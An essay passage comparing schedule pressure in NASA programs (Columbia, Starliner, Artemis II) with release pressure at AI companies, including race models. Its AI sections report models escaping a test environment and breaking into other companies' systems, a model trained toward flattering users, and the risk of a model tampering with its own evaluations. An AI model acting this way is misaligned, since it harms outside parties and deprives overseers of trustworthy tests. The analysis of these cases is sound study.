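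The influence of the schedule is easier to see in what happened after the launch. Analysts found the foam strike on film the next day, and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit because none of their cameras showed the damage clearly. Managers declined this and two other requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked about the foam mostly because it might delay the next flight. Worried about the paperwork for that launch, she looked up the argument managers had accepted in October, at a meeting she had attended, and wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Managers also sincerely believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the wing, and some of the technical staff agreed. On the second day of the flight, before anyone had done a proper analysis, a specialist wrote that the wing's leading edge was "extremely resilient" to impacts.

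Go fever describes the October decision well. It describes the launch of Columbia less well, because the foam did not come up at the readiness review and nobody had to overrule an objection. The later refusal to take pictures is a different case, because looking at the wing would not have committed NASA to any delay, and managers who thought the foam harmless had little reason to look. The board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew, but NASA would first have had to find the hole.

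### Starliner

After retiring the shuttle, NASA paid private companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it gave contracts to both SpaceX and Boeing, so that a fault in one spacecraft would not leave NASA without a way to fly crews. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. The investigations often stopped at the immediate cause or recorded the fault as unexplained.

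Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on Starliner's first crewed flight on June 5, 2024. As they approached the space station, five thrusters failed. For a time, Starliner could not move forward and the crew had only limited control over where it pointed. Controllers and the crew got four thrusters working again and docked. After a summer of argument, NASA sent Starliner home empty in September. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025, after more than nine months on a mission planned to last eight to 14 days.

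On February 19, 2026, NASA published an investigation of Starliner that drew on 66 interviews. The program had spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a scheduled launch date, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators wrote that "persistent proximity to launch over several years created a high-stress environment" and restricted the work done to reduce risk, as quoted by SpaceQ (2026). More than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", NASASpaceflight (2026) reported.

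Starliner was also a case of go fever, but its schedule pressure differed from Columbia's. A fixed date forces people to cut work to meet it. When a date keeps slipping by a few weeks, there never seems to be time for a long test, even though the delays add up to enough time for several. Testing had identified heat as a danger to Starliner's thrusters before its first flight in 2019, but NASA accepted the risk before the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand it.

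However, the investigators did not list the schedule as a root cause. They blamed NASA's hands-off contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft, and Boeing's poor systems engineering. They also blamed the culture of NASA's commercial crew program, where people wanted two successful companies so badly that they accepted more risk. Witnesses believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. During the debate over bringing the crew home, some people felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal in 1986. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one said that arguing against the optimists felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

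Whatever was wrong with the meetings, the people resisting the pressure won. NASA had strong reasons to want Starliner to succeed, but it still publicly chose a competitor's spacecraft to bring the crew back. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent without them, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board.

More than a year after the flight, NASA also classified it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Managers had not declared any mishap at the time, partly because they feared for the program's reputation. The category is broader than it sounds. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), it covers any failure that costs at least $2 million, and Starliner's had cost about a hundred times that. An unexpected loss of controlled flight can also qualify. Jared Isaacman, the head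 of NASA, said he was not comparing the flight to Challenger or Columbia. The classification puts the incident in the databases that later engineers search, which helps them learn from it.

Isaacman called decision-making and leadership the "most troubling failure", worse than the hardware. He wasn't neutral, since he was judging his predecessors and had flown twice on SpaceX's spacecraft as a private astronaut. But the investigators had finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office. He also defended keeping two providers, the aim that had distorted the program's judgment. His answer to the schedule problem was to stop announcing launch dates NASA couldn't meet. In September 2026 NASA said Starliner would next fly without a crew, as early as December. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for flying astronauts again.

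### Artemis II

While NASA was publishing these findings, it was also preparing to send four astronauts around the Moon in Orion, the Artemis crew capsule. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On the capsule's only previous flight to the Moon, the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, charred material instead broke off in chunks at more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general warned in a May 2024 report that a repeat "could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*.

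NASA spent about two years looking for the cause. Engineers heated blocks of Avcoat in test chambers and concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. Artemis I had used a "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises, and dips again. Between the dips the surface cooled, but gas kept forming underneath and couldn't escape. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the shield had not lost material in the same way, which supports this theory. The Artemis II shield was already built, so NASA kept it and changed the re-entry path. It planned to make later shields from more permeable material.

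The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He argued that NASA still couldn't predict when the material would crack or how the cracks would spread, and that tests on small blocks were a poor substitute for tests on a full-sized shield. He thought NASA was explaining away a known defect, as it had before both shuttle losses. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on an independent review of the shield. He didn't like the shield either, but thought NASA understood the problem well enough to fly. In January 2026 Isaacman met with both men and NASA's engineers to go over the evidence, and afterward expressed full confidence in the shield.

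There was a specific concern, and there was pressure too, since a new shield would have meant a long delay in a program that was already years late and racing China to the Moon. The two sides disagreed about whether the concern was still unresolved. NASA had delayed the flight, looked for a cause, tested its explanation, changed the plan and let its critics see the evidence. The managers who flew Columbia had done none of this about the foam. But Camarda objected to the quality of NASA's answer, which could still be wrong despite the long investigation.

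Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw "a little bit of char loss" at the edge of the heat shield, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. After reviewing underwater photographs and inspecting the capsule, NASA said the shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", quoted in Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up*.

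The safe return is very weak evidence that NASA was right to fly. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were weak evidence for the same reason, and this was only one flight. Even a critic who put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 20 would have expected a safe landing 95 percent of the time. Starliner also landed safely in 2024, and hardly anyone concludes that Wilmore and Williams should have been on it. A decision has to be judged on what people knew when they made it, so a disaster doesn't prove that the decision before it was reckless either.

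The light damage to the shield supports NASA's explanation, at least for this shield on this path. The crew's survival is much weaker evidence, because Orion could easily have come home safely with large pieces missing, as it did in 2022, if NASA had been wrong about the gas or if the new path hadn't relieved the pressure. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform* reported that NASA would send the shield to the Marshall center over the summer to take samples and X-ray the inside for cracks that never reached the surface.

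## Release pressure at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run safety evaluations before a release to test for dangerous abilities or behavior. This is harder than checking Orion's heat shield, which NASA can X-ray because its engineers know what a crack looks like. AI companies have no agreed list of what to look for or how long to look. A deadline can therefore cut the testing short without anyone breaking a rule, and outsiders will struggle to show that this happened.

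### Comparisons with NASA

Writers on AI safety who compare AI companies with NASA usually cite the Challenger disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used it to argue that catastrophes occur "even when competitive pressures are low". The example is odd because, although NASA had no rival shuttle to beat, it had promised more flights than it could manage, and Thiokol was about to face competitors for its contract.

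A 2026 essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, presents the Moon program as the good example and Challenger as the bad one. NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without first carrying out the uncrewed rocket flight and the lunar module test in its original plan, although the essay says that "no step was skipped." The Soviet Union flew no crews for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1 in April 1967, which contradicts the essay's claim that it pressed on after its failures.

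In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the comparison at greater length. They draw four warning signs from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, safety information that never reaches the people deciding, and overseers who lose their independence. They find all four at AI companies, though some of their evidence is thin. They argue, for instance, that people who urge caution at these companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

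They admit that they have no "smoking gun", and that resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies could also mean that companies are learning as they go. As a partial test, they propose checking whether a company changes its rules after learning something about safety or after a rival acts.

"Go fever" itself has hardly entered this discussion. Both Barkett and colleagues and the essay use Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance.

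### Three releases at OpenAI

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2024 it released its model GPT-4o after about a week of safety testing. Three people told The Washington Post that managers had set the launch date and that the safety team felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman, 2026).

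OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team agreed that they had completed all the tests, but called the compressed schedule "just not the best way to do it". So the team was under pressure to keep a date, but nobody quoted in the report named a danger in GPT-4o that the company had ignored. The critics complained that a week was too short to find one. OpenAI also delayed the model's voice feature for months to do more safety tests, which a company completely driven by go fever would be unlikely to do.

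In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, a model built to reason through problems step by step. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* summarizes the accounts of eight people, who said that testing of GPT-4 two years earlier had lasted six months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. That could well be true, and the two figures aren't quite comparable, since the six months covers the whole test period and the shorter figure covers only the testers with the least time. But automation mostly speeds up tests a company already knows how to run, and it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

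Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the release. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The update did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update three days after all users had received it.

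The OpenAI case resembles the Challenger teleconference more than the other two do. Like OpenAI's testers, Boisjoly couldn't quantify his worry, which was about cold rubber, and the managers went ahead because they considered the evidence inconclusive. But OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival, and its testers' unease was far vaguer than Boisjoly's. The company might have left embarrassing pressure out of its account, although it admitted a good deal else.

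None of the three cases clearly meets all three conditions for go fever. The first two involved pressure but no specific danger. The third involved a doubt, but no pressure was visible.

A release by Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, appears to come closer to go fever. According to the Apollo essay, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that its staff, under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. The company acknowledged that a model with the wrong goals could tamper with its own tests this way, but released the model and described the problem as "a risk we are actively monitoring". The case includes a specific concern, a shortage of time and a release. Whether the concern was unresolved depends on how Anthropic checked the software. The essay's only evidence that nobody outside the team checked it is that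 the company reported no such check.

### Rules that mention rivals

Both companies have since revised their safety policies to account for what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its overall protections strong. The reasoning is that strict limits on one model protect few people once an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere.

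In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, was not persuaded. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), and he blamed the companies for stalling laws that might have prevented a race.

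Both revisions look like drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because they respond to competitors. The test is a little too strict here, since a rival's release can change how much danger a second release adds. Still, the revisions matter for the next hard decision, because a manager at an AI company can now point to a written policy under which a rival's conduct is a reason to proceed. Mulloy, by contrast, had to argue on the night before launch that a new launch rule was unreasonable.

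### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The company had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested new safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the company's first pause in development over safety and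 noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident.

NASA also stopped flying after each of its disasters, but stopping is much easier once something has gone wrong. The Astra delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than the pause as a whole, because a test result was enough for OpenAI to slow the release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. OpenAI has since released Astra models. Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" in June when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking.

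Some delays that year were involuntary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of one of its models.

### A trap between rivals

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes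 every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

This doesn't sound much like go fever. At Marshall, the managers wanted to launch and thought it was safe, and the doubters worked for a contractor. Here the doubters include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki later wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term "prisoner's dilemma" for the situation of leaders who would like the option of slowing down but expect to lose if they do so alone.

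There are reasons to discount the letter somewhat. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and half of those signers worked at Anthropic. Signers give up little by asking for tools that someone else will build. It is also convenient for a company to believe that it can't stop alone, and Tegmark would say that the companies helped create this predicament.

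But companies can fall into this kind of trap without anyone being carried away. Economists have modeled races in which each competitor moves faster than it thinks safe because it expects its rivals to. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market is large enough, companies race toward human-level AI even though reaching it would, on average, leave them worse off.

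Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release timing of two companies that each have a new AI system that may be dangerous. Each company can release its system immediately, or test it for one period and release it in the next. A safe system earns a profit, while a dangerous one causes a catastrophe and its maker pays for part of the damage. If one company releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other company releases.

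Suppose two companies each have a system with a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, and a catastrophe would cost the system's maker ten times what a safe system earns in one period. Suppose also that testing catches every danger, the two systems' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and both periods count equally. An early release then loses money on average in the first period, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The companies would wait if they acted together. The table shows one company's expected profit over both periods under the model's formulas, where 100 is what a safe system earns in one period with the market to itself.

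| What the company and its rival do | Early company keeps 55% | Early company keeps 60% | Early company keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Both release early | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| It releases early, the rival waits | 42 | 46 | 54 |
| It waits, the rival releases early | 43 | 39 | 30 |

If the early company keeps 70 percent of the market, releasing early earns more whatever the rival does, so both release early and earn 42 instead of the 47 they would earn if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, each company does best by copying the other. Both can wait, but if each expects the other to rush, both rush. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to "fear of missing out", and it is the part of the model closest to go fever. At 55 percent, the advantage of being first is too small to matter, and both wait.

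The two cases also need different remedies. A believable promise would be enough in the 60 percent case, because neither company gains by breaking it. In the 70 percent case, each company would gain by breaking its promise, so they would need inspections and penalties, which is roughly what the signers of the letter wanted governments to prepare.

In the model, companies can also wait too long to release. If testing is unreliable and the two systems share the same dangers, everyone learns from the first release whether the technology is safe. Each company would then rather let the other release first. Both may hold back even when an early release would earn them more in total, so a company that waits isn't necessarily being careful. "Too long" here means too long for the companies' joint profits. If a catastrophe would hurt the public far more than the companies, the public may be better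 off when the companies wait.

### How far a release resembles a launch

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw a dangerous system after one period and prevent any further harm. That was roughly true of the flattering GPT-4o update, but nobody could stop the Challenger launch once the boosters had lit. An AI company can therefore reasonably accept some risks that a launch director can't, as long as the early harm is small and someone is watching for it.

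A company cannot fully withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 eleven days after opening access to the model on its own servers (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026), and from then on it could not recall every copy. Withdrawing a model would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident either, because that began in the company's own tests.

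Safety limits are also much vaguer for AI. Thiokol's motor had a rated temperature range, and the forecast for January 28 was below it, while OpenAI's testers had only a feeling about a chatbot's tone. Barkett and colleagues concede that with AI the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often "simply unclear". This makes go fever easy to allege but hard to prove, because some question about a model is always open and a company can nearly always say it has looked into it. Thresholds written down in advance help, as they did with Astra, but the company that wants to release the model also writes the threshold and runs the test.

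When an AI company delays a release, a rival may release a similar model with weaker safeguards, whereas no other, less careful agency would have launched Challenger if NASA had waited for a warmer day. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, American companies had less to gain from holding back comparable models. If a rival is two months behind, a six-month delay keeps a dangerous ability from the public for two months at most.

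Two months can still be useful, for example to repair software before attackers learn to exploit it. The rival's version may also reach fewer people than it seems to, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run Kimi K3. Every company can make this argument about every other, whatever its own tests have found, so a manager who relies on it should be able to name the rival and say how far behind it is.
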